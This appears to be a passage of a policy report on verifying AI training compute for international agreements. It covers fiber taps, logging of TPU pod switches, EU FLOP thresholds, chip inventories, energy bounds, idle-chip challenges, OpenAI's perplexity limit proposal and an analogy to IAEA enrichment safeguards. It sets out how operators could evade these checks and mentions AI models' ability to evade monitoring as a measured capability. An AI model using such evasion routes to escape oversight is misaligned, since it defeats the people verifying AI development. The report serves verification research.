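A verifier has to record traffic between machines inside the building to get evidence of training that never leaves it. The main obstacle is the volume of that traffic. In the earlier example, 256 GPUs sent less than 1 Gbps of answers to customers, but Cankaya estimates that the links between those GPUs and the rest of the building could carry about 205,000 Gbps. A tap on an internal link can therefore record only a tiny sample. The machines also exchange data so often that small delays can slow a whole job, so an internal tap should copy traffic without delaying it, whereas a tap at the edge can hold traffic briefly and resend it.

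### Splitting the light

A passive splitter diverts a fixed share of the light in a fiber, usually 10 to 50 percent, to a second fiber, according to CommScope's *Designing for fiber TAPs*. The light encodes data as rapid changes in brightness. Both outputs show the same changes, so the second fiber carries a complete but dimmer copy. The splitter adds no delay.

This doesn't work with copper. On the newest copper links, the signal can weaken by a factor of about 30,000, and the receiving chip needs elaborate processing to recover it. A tap would have to do the same processing and then send out a fresh signal.

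The limit on tapping fiber is how much light the link can spare. Engineers measure losses in decibels (dB):

loss = 10 × log₁₀(power in ÷ power out)

The losses along a link add up. A 50/50 splitter halves the light, which is a loss of 3.0 dB. A test sheet from the manufacturer Thorlabs gives 3.09 dB for a real one. A 90/10 splitter leaves 90 percent of the light on the original fiber, a loss of 0.46 dB, and a 95/5 splitter loses 0.22 dB. Cankaya adds as much as 0.2 dB for imperfections in the splitter and 0.1 dB for the two splices that join it to the fiber.

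Welch, Nicholl and colleagues (2015), in *400G-PSM4*, proposed a maximum loss of 3 dB for 400 Gbps links of up to 500 meters. IEEE 802.3 (2015), the group that writes the Ethernet standards, adopted a later version of the proposal as the basis for 400GBASE-DR4, now a common type of link. A 50/50 splitter would use up the full 3 dB. NVIDIA's cabling rules (2025) set a stricter limit of 2 dB. The table assumes 100 meters of fiber and four connectors at 0.35 dB each, which together lose 1.44 dB without a tap.

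| Splitter | Loss, including splices | Left of the 3 dB budget | Left of NVIDIA's 2 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3.31 dB | −1.75 dB | −2.75 dB |
| 90/10 | 0.76 dB | 0.80 dB | −0.20 dB |
| 95/5 | 0.52 dB | 1.04 dB | 0.04 dB |

Cankaya concludes that both 90/10 and 95/5 splitters are feasible on this kind of fiber. Under NVIDIA's rules, the 90/10 splitter would fail in this example and the 95/5 splitter would barely fit. The result depends partly on which connections are counted. *Optical Network Tapping*, by the cabling company Siemon, leaves out the connections into the transceivers at each end, and doing the same here would add 0.7 dB to every figure in the last two columns. But Siemon also lists a maximum loss of 2.1 dB for a 70/30 splitter, about 0.55 dB more than the split alone would cause, so real products can lose more than Cankaya allows for.

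Some links also have much less light to spare than others. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's datacenters showing that received power varies widely, and expects even 0.5 dB of extra loss to measurably increase failures across a large site. One failed link can interrupt a training job on thousands of GPUs.

The diverted light must also be strong enough to read. A typical 400 Gbps transmitter sends 1 to 2 milliwatts on each of its four lanes, so a 90/10 splitter gives the tap 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts per lane. The best simple receiver that Cankaya found needs about 0.1 milliwatts. More sensitive receivers already in production need about 0.06, which might make a 95/5 split workable. But at twice the speed per lane, the best simple receiver needs three times as much light, so the tap would probably need an amplifier.

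Faster links are unlikely to have more optical power to spare for taps. Welch (2022), in *Baseline Proposals for 800GBASE-DR4, 800GBASE-DR4-2, and 800GBASE-FR4*, kept the loss budget for 500-meter links at 3 dB. For the next generation, Welch, Parthasarthy and colleagues (2026), in *Building Toward a Baseline*, expect receivers to become about 3 dB less sensitive, with limited scope for brighter transmitters. They also ask whether the current model of link losses suits AI networks. Reconsidering that model would be a good opportunity to reserve half a decibel for taps, but optical power will already be scarce.

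Some operators use multimode fiber for short links because its transceivers are cheaper. Cankaya doesn't expect passive taps to be practical there, mostly because no suitable amplifier exists. Replacing those transceivers would cost roughly 1 percent of the site's total cost, or roughly 0.1 percent if the operator instead ordered transceivers suitable for tapping from the start.

### Recording one link at a time

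Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on each of the 256 links that leave a 256-GPU unit. Each splitter sends a copy of the signal down a second fiber to an optical switch, which connects one of these fibers at a time, chosen at random, to a recording device. The operator can't tell which link the device is recording. The device would record about 20 Gbps, which is 0.01 percent of the links' combined capacity.

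A small sample can be enough because training repeats the same kind of transfer so many times. If the verifier has a chance *p* of recording part of any one transfer, the chance of recording at least one of *n* transfers is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.01 percent and a hidden run exchanges gradients every ten seconds, it makes 8,640 exchanges a day and has a 58 percent chance of appearing in the recordings on the first day. Low-communication training gives the verifier far fewer opportunities to record an exchange. The table shows the chance of recording at least one exchange over a 90-day run with ten-second steps.

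| Synchronization | Exchanges in 90 days | Chance if p = 0.01% | Chance if p = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 777,600 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Every 100 steps | 7,776 | 54% | Over 99.9% |
| Every 500 steps | 1,555 | 14% | 96% |

The 0.01 percent figure is pessimistic because it assumes each exchange is a single packet on a single link. Suppose the recorder picks one direction of one link every second and records it for a twentieth of that second. A compressed 50-gigabyte update for the 100-billion-weight model would occupy one 400 Gbps link for a full second, so the recorder would have about a 1 in 512 chance, or 0.2 percent, of catching part of it. If the operator spread the update over all 256 links, the transfer would take only 4 milliseconds, but the chance would rise to about 3 percent. Both columns assume that the recorder's choices are independent and that the operator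 can't predict them.

A verifier also needs to know which computation a recording came from. Cankaya suggests that operators label each transfer with its job, type of data, layer and training step, so that a verifier can re-run the right piece of work and compare. The wrong computation is very unlikely to produce the same fragment of a gradient or KV cache, so if an operator labeled a gradient as cache, the re-run wouldn't match. Baker and colleagues still list as unsolved the general problem of showing, from the data that a cluster's accelerators exchange, that the cluster ran only the declared work.

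The taps may have to keep the data itself rather than a hash of it, because a re-run that differs by one bit would not match the hash. The recordings would then contain the operator's secrets and need the same protection as the sealed facility. If the links were always full, 20 Gbps would come to about 79 petabytes a year for each 256-GPU unit. Storing that would cost about €1.4 million at the hard-drive prices in the previous section, far more than the taps. A verifier would probably have to check the samples within days and delete them, or record less.

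### What the taps would cost

The main parts needed to tap one unit are an optical switch, which costs $10,000 to $15,000, and a $5,000 FPGA to process the data. The splitters are cheap. Cankaya puts the total at about $25,000, or 0.2 percent of the unit's $12 million cost, which is derived from Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1. If the operator also has to replace transceivers, the total could reach 1.5 percent. For a $9.3 billion site, tapping would cost about $19 million to $140 million.

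Cankaya made these estimates with substantial contributions from Anjay Friedman and Mauricio Baker. The estimates are based largely on retail prices and cover only parts, not guards or long-term storage of the samples.

Tapping the links to the datacenter's storage would cost extra. Cankaya thinks these taps could hash all the traffic, which would show when machines load a model, read a dataset or save a copy of the weights. The extra cost is given as 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the site's cost in the note's main text, but as 0.6 to 0.75 percent in the detailed calculation, which doesn't include replacing any transceivers.

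Supply may be a bigger problem than price. When Cankaya was writing, the world's stock of chips was roughly equivalent to 15 million H100s. Covering that many at one optical switch per 256 chips would take about 58,600 switches, but manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya therefore expects verifiers to begin at the edge, add storage taps within about a year, and extend coverage to the links between accelerators over several years.

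### Google's pods

Google's TPU pods are the hardest optical systems to tap. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) describes how Google builds them from cubes, each with 64 chips arranged four by four by four. Copper cables connect the chips inside a cube. Optical links run from the cube's six faces to optical circuit switches, which join the cubes into a larger network.

In Google's switch, light from each incoming fiber hits two tiny mirrors that tilt to steer it into an outgoing fiber. The light never becomes an electrical signal, so the same switch works at any data rate. *Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with 136 ports on each side that changes its connections in milliseconds and weakens the light by at most 2 dB.

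Google also sends light both ways through each fiber. A device called a circulator at each end passes outgoing light from the transmitter to the fiber and incoming light from the fiber to the receiver. This halves the number of cables and switch ports, but the two circulators add roughly 2 to 4 dB of loss, according to *On the Design of Physical Topology in OCS-based Clusters* (2024). With the switch, the total is up to 6 dB before counting connectors, twice the entire budget of the ordinary 400 Gbps link. Google designs its own transceivers to handle this loss. Light that bounces back from a badly made splice also interferes with data coming the other way.

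Cankaya therefore thinks tapping these links may require new technology or different transceivers. Ordinary transceivers with a separate fiber for each direction would solve part of the problem, but Google would need twice as many switch ports.

The gap matters because the pods are so large. A TPU 8t pod has 9,600 chips (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). Even if each chip were only as fast as the accelerator in the first section, the pod could complete the 174,000 accelerator-day training run in 18 days. At 16 bytes per weight, its 2.1 petabytes of fast memory could hold everything needed to train a model about twice the size of the 60-trillion-weight model Lucid Computing considered. The gradients would never leave the pod, so taps on its outside links would miss the synchronization, and capping the bandwidth of those links would not slow it.

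The run would still need data from outside. Gupta and Mugazambi explain that TPU 8t racks reach storage through a separate network, which a verifier could tap. At four bytes per token, the 10 trillion training tokens take up 40 terabytes, and reading them over 18 days would average 0.2 Gbps. Each saved copy of the model would add 1.6 terabytes. Random sampling could easily miss traffic this light, so the verifier would need a complete record of the storage links.

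### Could a verifier log the wiring?

An inspector can trace ordinary cables to see which machines are connected, and can expect those connections to stay the same until someone moves a cable. In a TPU pod, the operator can change the connections with a software command. According to ServeTheHome's report on a Google talk at the Hot Chips 2026 conference, the switches can divide a pod into slices of any size or shape. A pod split into 150 separate cubes during an inspection could be reconnected as a single machine a moment later.

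The fibers stay in place, and each switch can connect only the fibers plugged into it. Inspectors can therefore determine which arrangements are possible, but not which one the operator is using.

For that, the verifier would need a log of the switch settings. Nobody seems to have published a design for one. The records would be small, since a setting for Google's published switch is a list of up to 136 pairs of ports. The operator must already keep track of these settings to run the network. Urata and colleagues describe software that automatically reconnects the links when Google expands a datacenter network, then tests each link before using it.

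It is harder to check that the log is true. Urata and colleagues mention that each switch uses a camera image to control its mirrors. A verifier might copy that image and compare the mirrors' positions with the log, without relying on the operator's control software. Both sides would still need to trust the camera or guard it. The verifier could also occasionally send test signals through the switch to see where they come out.

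A reliable log would show that 9,600 chips worked as one machine for 18 days, which would be hard to explain as ordinary service to customers. It wouldn't show what the chips computed, and it wouldn't reveal a run that used many small slices and synchronized them over the datacenter's other network. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, that network can link more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips.

The switches could also keep a pod divided into small slices, much like the capped pods in the bandwidth proposals, if changing a setting required the verifier's approval. Urata and colleagues list robotic switches that take minutes to move each connection and hold their positions without power, which might suit this purpose better than fast mirrors. *TPU v4* (2023) compares the optical switch to a plugboard that skips failed units, but waiting for approval would delay those changes, so Google would lose some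 reliability.

### Copper racks and optics in the chip package

Links inside a rack may carry no light for an optical tap to split. Nvidia's racks connect 72 GPUs with copper, and in April 2026 Cankaya described a 576-GPU system as on the horizon. Cankaya thinks one such rack could train a model that counted as frontier at the time. To finish the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP run in 90 days, each of its GPUs would need to sustain about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, a little over three times the speed of the accelerator in the first section. That seems plausible for a newer chip.

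Cankaya suggests two ways to tap copper. Nvidia could modify the switch chips inside the rack to copy a sample of the traffic to a monitoring port, which wouldn't delay the original. Alternatively, the operator could insert retimers, which are chips that clean up a signal and send it on, and the tap could copy data from inside them. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds of delay at each hop, and their makers would have to add an output for the tap. Cankaya expects at least a year of work before manufacturing could start. Both options depend on a chipmaker's cooperation, so they have the same trust problem as attestation.

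Encryption also creates a conflict with attestation. If Nvidia's hardware encrypts the links between GPUs and hides the keys even from the datacenter's operator, nobody can decrypt a recorded sample later. An agreement that relied on taps might have to require operators to turn off this protection on the tapped links.

Today's optical links mostly use separate transceivers that plug into the equipment. Co-packaged optics convert signals to light inside the chip's own package, so fiber may eventually replace some of the copper. The photonics company Lightmatter is developing this technology. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects*, by its engineers Madhavan, Carson and colleagues (2026), gives a reach of about one meter for copper and one kilometer for optics. The paper models a group of 1,152 GPUs in 16 racks, all connected as tightly as the 72 in a copper rack,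 and calculates that the group would read prompts up to 2.9 times as fast with current chips. These were a vendor's simulations from August 2026, not measurements from a working system of that size.

This would move traffic that is now in copper back onto fiber, where a verifier's splitter might reach it. But Lightmatter's design sends 16 colors of light through each two-way fiber, totaling 1.6 terabits per second, so a tap would have to separate the colors as well as the directions. Operators also couldn't swap in a brighter transceiver to make up for the light lost to the splitter, so the manufacturer would have to design the chip with enough light for a tap.

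## Counting total compute across different chips

A compute limit is based on a running total of the operations that went into one model, over months and possibly at several sites. Taps and power probes don't produce that total. The European Union already has rules that depend on it, and relies on developers to calculate it themselves.

### The European rules

The European Commission's guidelines set the lower of the EU's two compute thresholds for AI models, and the AI Act sets the higher. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP is a general-purpose model. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, it presumes that the model also poses systemic risk. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report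 serious incidents. These figures come from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, and the EU amended the Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

In those guidelines, the European Commission (2025) lets developers estimate the total by any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. It describes two. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips N, the time in seconds L, the chips' peak speed H and the utilization U, which is the share of that peak the chips actually reach:

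C = N × L × H × U

The architecture method calculates the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data. For ordinary large language models, it uses the formula from the first section, 6 × weights × training tokens.

The computation included in the total depends on the threshold. For the lower threshold, developers count only computation that contributes directly to weight updates, while for the higher one they count nearly everything that improves the model before release, including generating private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count all 100, so discarded rollouts seem to count too.

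The compute used to generate synthetic data can determine whether a model reaches the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Training the 100-billion-weight model from the first section takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer also used a model of that size to write 20 trillion tokens of private text, at two operations per weight per token, that would add 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring the total to 10²⁵. Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, so publishing the text would bring the total back down to 6 × 10²⁴.

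Developers can leave out evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of reward models or of a larger model from which the new one was distilled. They can also exclude recomputation, in which chips repeat parts of the forward pass because storing the results would take too much memory. Repeating the whole pass raises the work from six operations per weight per token to eight, so a perfect counter on the chips would count 8 × 10²⁴ operations for a run that the developer correctly declared as 6 × 10²⁴.

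### One run counted both ways

Suppose the developer trains this model on 2,000 H100s. The guidelines put the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second. At 40.4 percent utilization, the run takes 7.5 million seconds, or 87 days, and the hardware method gives:

2,000 × 7.5 × 10⁶ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.404 ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The architecture method gives the same figure, but this is weaker confirmation than an independent method would provide. Developers commonly calculate utilization by dividing the operations the model needs by the operations the chips could have done at peak, so the hardware figure is itself calculated from the architecture figure. The Commission's examples assume 50 percent utilization, which would give 7.4 × 10²⁴ here.

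Now suppose the developer splits the run between 2,000 older A100s, which calculate in a 16-bit number format, and 1,000 H100s using an 8-bit format. The guidelines use a peak of 300 trillion operations per second for the A100. Switching to 8 bits usually doubles the speed of older Nvidia chips, as the commentator Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. That puts the H100's peak at 1,978 trillion. With utilization of 40 percent on the A100s and 30 percent on the H100s, the run takes 83 days:

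A100s: 2,000 × 7.2 × 10⁶ × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴

H100s: 1,000 × 7.2 × 10⁶ × 1.978 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴

The total is still 6 × 10²⁴ operations, because the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Under the guidelines, developers with mixed hardware should average the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. A developer who averaged utilization the same way would use 36.7 percent and get 6.8 × 10²⁴, which is 13 percent too high because the faster chips had the lower utilization. The guidelines permit an error of that size.

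Counting total compute is much harder for an outsider who knows only the number of chips and the dates. The table shows the totals they would calculate for the same split run.

| Assumed utilization, all chips | H100s assumed to use 16 bits | H100s assumed to use 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 40 percent | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 7.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 50 percent | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.3 × 10²⁴ |
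| 60 percent | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 percent (upper bound) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

Even without the last row, the estimates vary more than threefold, and one is over the threshold. Newer hardware will widen the range, because 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit on Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Nesov.

Outsiders can also easily get the architecture method wrong, because it requires the number of active weights. Using all of Composer 2's weights instead would overestimate its training compute about 32-fold.

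### Chip inventories and undeclared chips

The number of chips is the easiest input to check. The count would come from the same kind of chip registry that attestation needs. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret datacenters because few companies can make the chips, while many small sites can now work together as one large one.

A verifier could have the chips report their own location instead of relying on inspectors and cameras. Each chip would sign replies to servers in different parts of the world, and the verifier would time the replies. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds of a server's request must come from less than 500 kilometers away. As with attestation, an operator who extracted the chip's private key could fake the reply.

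An inventory has to be nearly complete to enforce a threshold as low as the EU's 10²⁵ operations. At the speed assumed in the first section, about 800 accelerators could perform that many operations in a year. That is about 0.005 percent of the world's stock, which Cankaya put at the equivalent of roughly 15 million H100s. If one percent of the stock were missing from the inventory, those chips could perform 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations a year. Inventories are therefore much better suited to ruling out enormous secret runs than to enforcing the EU's threshold.

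### Energy as an upper bound

Energy use puts a ceiling on computing, since each kind of chip can perform only so many operations per joule:

operations ≤ energy used × most operations per joule

Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at its 16-bit peak. The 2,000 H100s in the 87-day run would use at most 2.9 gigawatt-hours, enough for 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the chips could have used 8-bit arithmetic, that limit doubles to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the true figure. A verifier could therefore use the energy alone to rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not one of 10²⁵.

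This is the same ceiling a full chip count would give, but the meter also covers chips at the site that the operator didn't declare, unless a hidden generator powers them. The verifier has to know the most efficient chip that could be there, because an operator who secretly installed newer chips could do more computing with the same electricity.

Ansari rates power metering as usable today for coarse checks and notes that datacenters already have the meters. Infrared imaging could also find some undeclared sites by their heat. But a training run can use a very small share of a modern site's power. Ansari cites BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or a thousandth of the power of Meta's 150-megawatt datacenter.

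### Counters on the chip

Counting operations directly would remove the need to guess utilization. H100s already have counters for operations, memory accesses and data sent over their links. Ansari considers these the weakest option against a determined operator, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can access them through the firmware. The counters might be good enough for domestic rules if cloud providers cooperate.

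Petrie's more secure design would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and the chip needs a signed license to continue once the allowance runs out. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, the design would use about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker can't defeat the chip by disabling one block, but every block is physically exposed. No working prototype existed when Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026.

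Even with a secure counter, the verifier would need to know which operations to count. The total would include evaluations and recomputation unless someone subtracted them, and the verifier would have to check the subtraction.

### Challenges for idle chips

Operators will declare some chips as idle, and a verifier could test this with a memory challenge. The verifier fills a chip's memory with random data, then asks for a hash of all of it combined with a fresh random number. Random data can't be compressed, so the chip has no room for a model while it holds the data.

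The test works because of its deadline. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, reading at the 4 terabytes per second assumed in the first section, could read all its data in 20 milliseconds. If the operator kept 40 gigabytes of weights on the chip and moved half the random data to another machine, fetching that half over a link of 50 gigabytes per second would take 800 milliseconds, a delay that is easy to notice. Over the 900-gigabyte-per-second links inside a rack, it would take only 44 milliseconds, so the verifier would have to challenge every chip in the rack at once.

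An operator could also copy the weights elsewhere before the challenge and reload them afterwards. To prevent this, the verifier could leave the random data in place and ask for new hashes at unpredictable times. This suits a chip meant to stay idle for weeks. A chip that serves customers needs most of its memory for weights and KV caches, so the verifier could fill only what is left. That might still hinder training, which needs far more memory per weight than inference does.

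A computation challenge tests the arithmetic units. The verifier sends random matrices to multiply, enough for 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, which take an H100 about 51 seconds at its 16-bit peak. A chip that was running another job half the time would need twice as long. To check that a returned matrix C equals A × B, the verifier picks a random vector x and compares A × (B × x) with C × x, which takes far fewer operations than the full multiplication. A wrong answer is very unlikely to pass several such tests.

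Real chips don't reach their peak, so the deadline needs slack. If the deadline assumes 70 percent of peak and the chip can reach 80 percent, the operator has about an eighth of the chip's time left for other work. The challenge also uses a lot of electricity to show that a chip is doing no useful work. The operator could have a hidden chip answer instead, so the replies would need a signature from the tested chip's own key, and this check would have the weaknesses of attestation.

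Nobody seems to have published a trial of either kind of challenge on a working AI cluster. The timings above come from simple arithmetic, and congestion or ordinary faults could easily make an honest operator's chip respond late.

### A site's total and a model's total

Inventories, meters and counters all measure a site, but the EU's thresholds apply to a model. A site that performs 10²⁶ operations in a year could have used them all to train one model, or contributed a little to the training of hundreds.

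Billing records help with part of this, because cloud providers already know how many chip-hours each customer bought. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would issue warnings as a customer approached a set fraction of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. But a customer could divide a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP equally among three providers. Each would see 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold, and none would see computing on the customer's own machines. To add up the parts, the verifier needs customers' real identities and a way to match jobs across companies, which may be in different countries.

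If a developer merges two models or starts from existing weights, the guidelines also count the compute used to train the earlier models. Some of that training may have happened years earlier at another company, so a verifier would need a record of which weights were derived from which, such as the signed hashes described in the section on attestation.

The Commission has had some power to demand such information since August 2, 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it has few people to do this. The evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

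### Why a total may not be worth much

Cankaya argues that aggregate figures are weak evidence of compliance. A correct total for a site is consistent with almost any mix of permitted and forbidden work, so the verifier still has to find out what the operations were for.

A model's total training compute may also be a poor guide to its capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He adds that outside estimates have typically been too high. According to backslashN, Anthropic has confirmed that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning.

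This makes it hard to choose a threshold. Ansari notes that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months while the EU's threshold has not changed. He cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. By Kaplan's figures, most of 2026's Claude models would then fall below it.

The uncertainty about precision that affected the hypothetical run also made an outsider's estimate of a real one wrong by a large factor. Nesov had guessed that one generation of Claude Opus models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. After Kaplan's post, Nesov supposed that pre-training had taken a quarter as many operations, but cut the hardware estimate only by half, to about 25,000 H100s, partly because Anthropic may have used the slower 16-bit format.

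backslashN thinks the low figures weaken treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters, because a cluster too small to be monitored may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov is less alarmed and points out that the required amount depends on which capabilities are dangerous. Nesov roughly estimates that matching Claude Fable 5, a leading model from June 2026, would still take about 10²⁶ operations with the newest training methods. A run of that size would take about 8,000 H100-class chips one year. On that estimate, compute limits still have some value, but they would have to fall as training methods improve, and so would the number of chips a verifier can safely miss.

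### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed measuring the model instead of the compute. On November 22, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued for using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the proposal eight days later in a broader call for limits on superintelligence.

To calculate it, a tester runs text through the model and notes the probability p that the model gave to each actual next token:

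log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and lower values of both are better. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin flip. Developers usually call a model's log-perplexity after pre-training its loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, so progress in prediction is the best thing to track. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree on a limit and not pass it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for example with a replacement for today's monitoring of written reasoning. The later call did not specify where the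 first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

The limit might soon need revising. OpenAI published scores for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Crossing Pachocki's window of 0.02 would take eleven months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

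Log-perplexity is also difficult to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the score per token. If two models are equally uncertain about a passage overall, and one splits it into 100 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.70, the other would have a log-perplexity of 0.54 if it split the passage into 130 tokens. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. The companies would also need to use the same test text, and for now each uses its own.

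Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but objects to basing a limit on it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes three objections. The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from later reinforcement learning, as the figures for four OpenAI models illustrate. The second is that developers can change the loss by adjusting the training mixture or the format of the test. The third is that a cap on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

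| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores well below o3 and o1 on the index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

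For a verifier, perplexity has a clear advantage over FLOP because it depends only on the finished weights, no matter how many sites, chip types or number formats the developer used. A sealed facility could run the model on secret test text and release only the score. But the prover could hand over a weaker version of the model, or not disclose its strongest one. The verifier would still have to link the tested weights to the ones in use, and account for enough chips to show that there was no better model elsewhere.

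## Uranium enrichment plants: one facility, a permitted or a forbidden product

Nuclear inspectors have spent decades checking facilities that can serve either a permitted or a forbidden purpose. A uranium enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, much as a datacenter can serve customers or train a model. Shavit makes this comparison and notes that the same types of centrifuge can make both products, "just run for longer and in a different configuration". Shavit finds the results encouraging, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons while 33 benefit from nuclear power.

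The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons have to declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it, an arrangement known as safeguards.

### How enrichment works

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel that is 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons designers typically want about 90 percent.

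To enrich uranium, operators turn it into a gas and spin it in a centrifuge. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift toward the wall, so the gas near the center has slightly more uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators connect many in a cascade, where each stage sends its enriched gas to the next stage and its depleted gas back to the previous one.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent uranium-235 is done by the time it reaches 5 percent. A sample of 1,000 natural uranium atoms has about 7 of uranium-235 and 993 of uranium-238. If no uranium-235 is lost, enriching the sample to 5 percent means removing 860 uranium-238 atoms, and going from there to 90 percent means removing only 132 more.

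Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

work = P × V(x_P) + T × V(x_T) − F × V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

F, P and T are the masses, in kilograms, of feed, product and tails (the depleted leftovers), and x is the share of uranium-235 in each. The table applies the formula to 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in 90 percent enriched uranium. That amount is the IAEA's "significant quantity" for highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb.

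| Starting enrichment | Enrichment of tails | Uranium needed | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent (natural) | 0.3 percent | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU |
| 5 percent | 1 percent | 618 kg | 1,070 SWU |
| 20 percent | 5 percent | 157 kg | 261 SWU |
| 60 percent | 20 percent | 49 kg | 62 SWU |

A commercial plant with a capacity of a million SWU a year does 5,360 SWU of work in two days. A small share of a large plant's capacity is therefore enough for a violation, just as two percent of a large site's chip time is enough for the training run.

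A cascade built for reactor fuel has too few stages to reach 90 percent in one pass, so the operator would have to change the piping or feed the product of one cascade into another. A change of feed alone can sometimes raise the enrichment level substantially. Five cascades at Fordow, an underground plant in Iran, had been enriching natural uranium to at most 5 percent. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA that it would start feeding them uranium already enriched to 5 percent, to produce 20 percent, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency asked for more details the same day so that it could have the right safeguards in place before the change.

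### Declarations and accounts

An operator could cheat by removing declared uranium, enriching uranium it never declared, or enriching declared uranium further than it said it would. The IAEA combines several methods because no single one detects all three.

Verification begins when the country describes the plant's layout, equipment and capacity, and inspectors visit to check this. Under the current rules, the country must submit the description as soon as it decides to build. An older version of the rules let it wait until 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. Iran went back to the older version in 2021, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) notes that no other country with significant nuclear activities under comparable safeguards follows it.

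Inspectors then check the operator's accounts by weighing cylinders, measuring their enrichment and taking samples for a laboratory. The basic calculation is:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − removals − closing inventory

Suppose a small plant processes 100 tonnes of natural uranium in a year.

| Item | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 100 kg |
| Received in natural uranium | 711 kg |
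| Shipped as reactor-grade uranium | 430 kg |
| Removed as tails | 270 kg |
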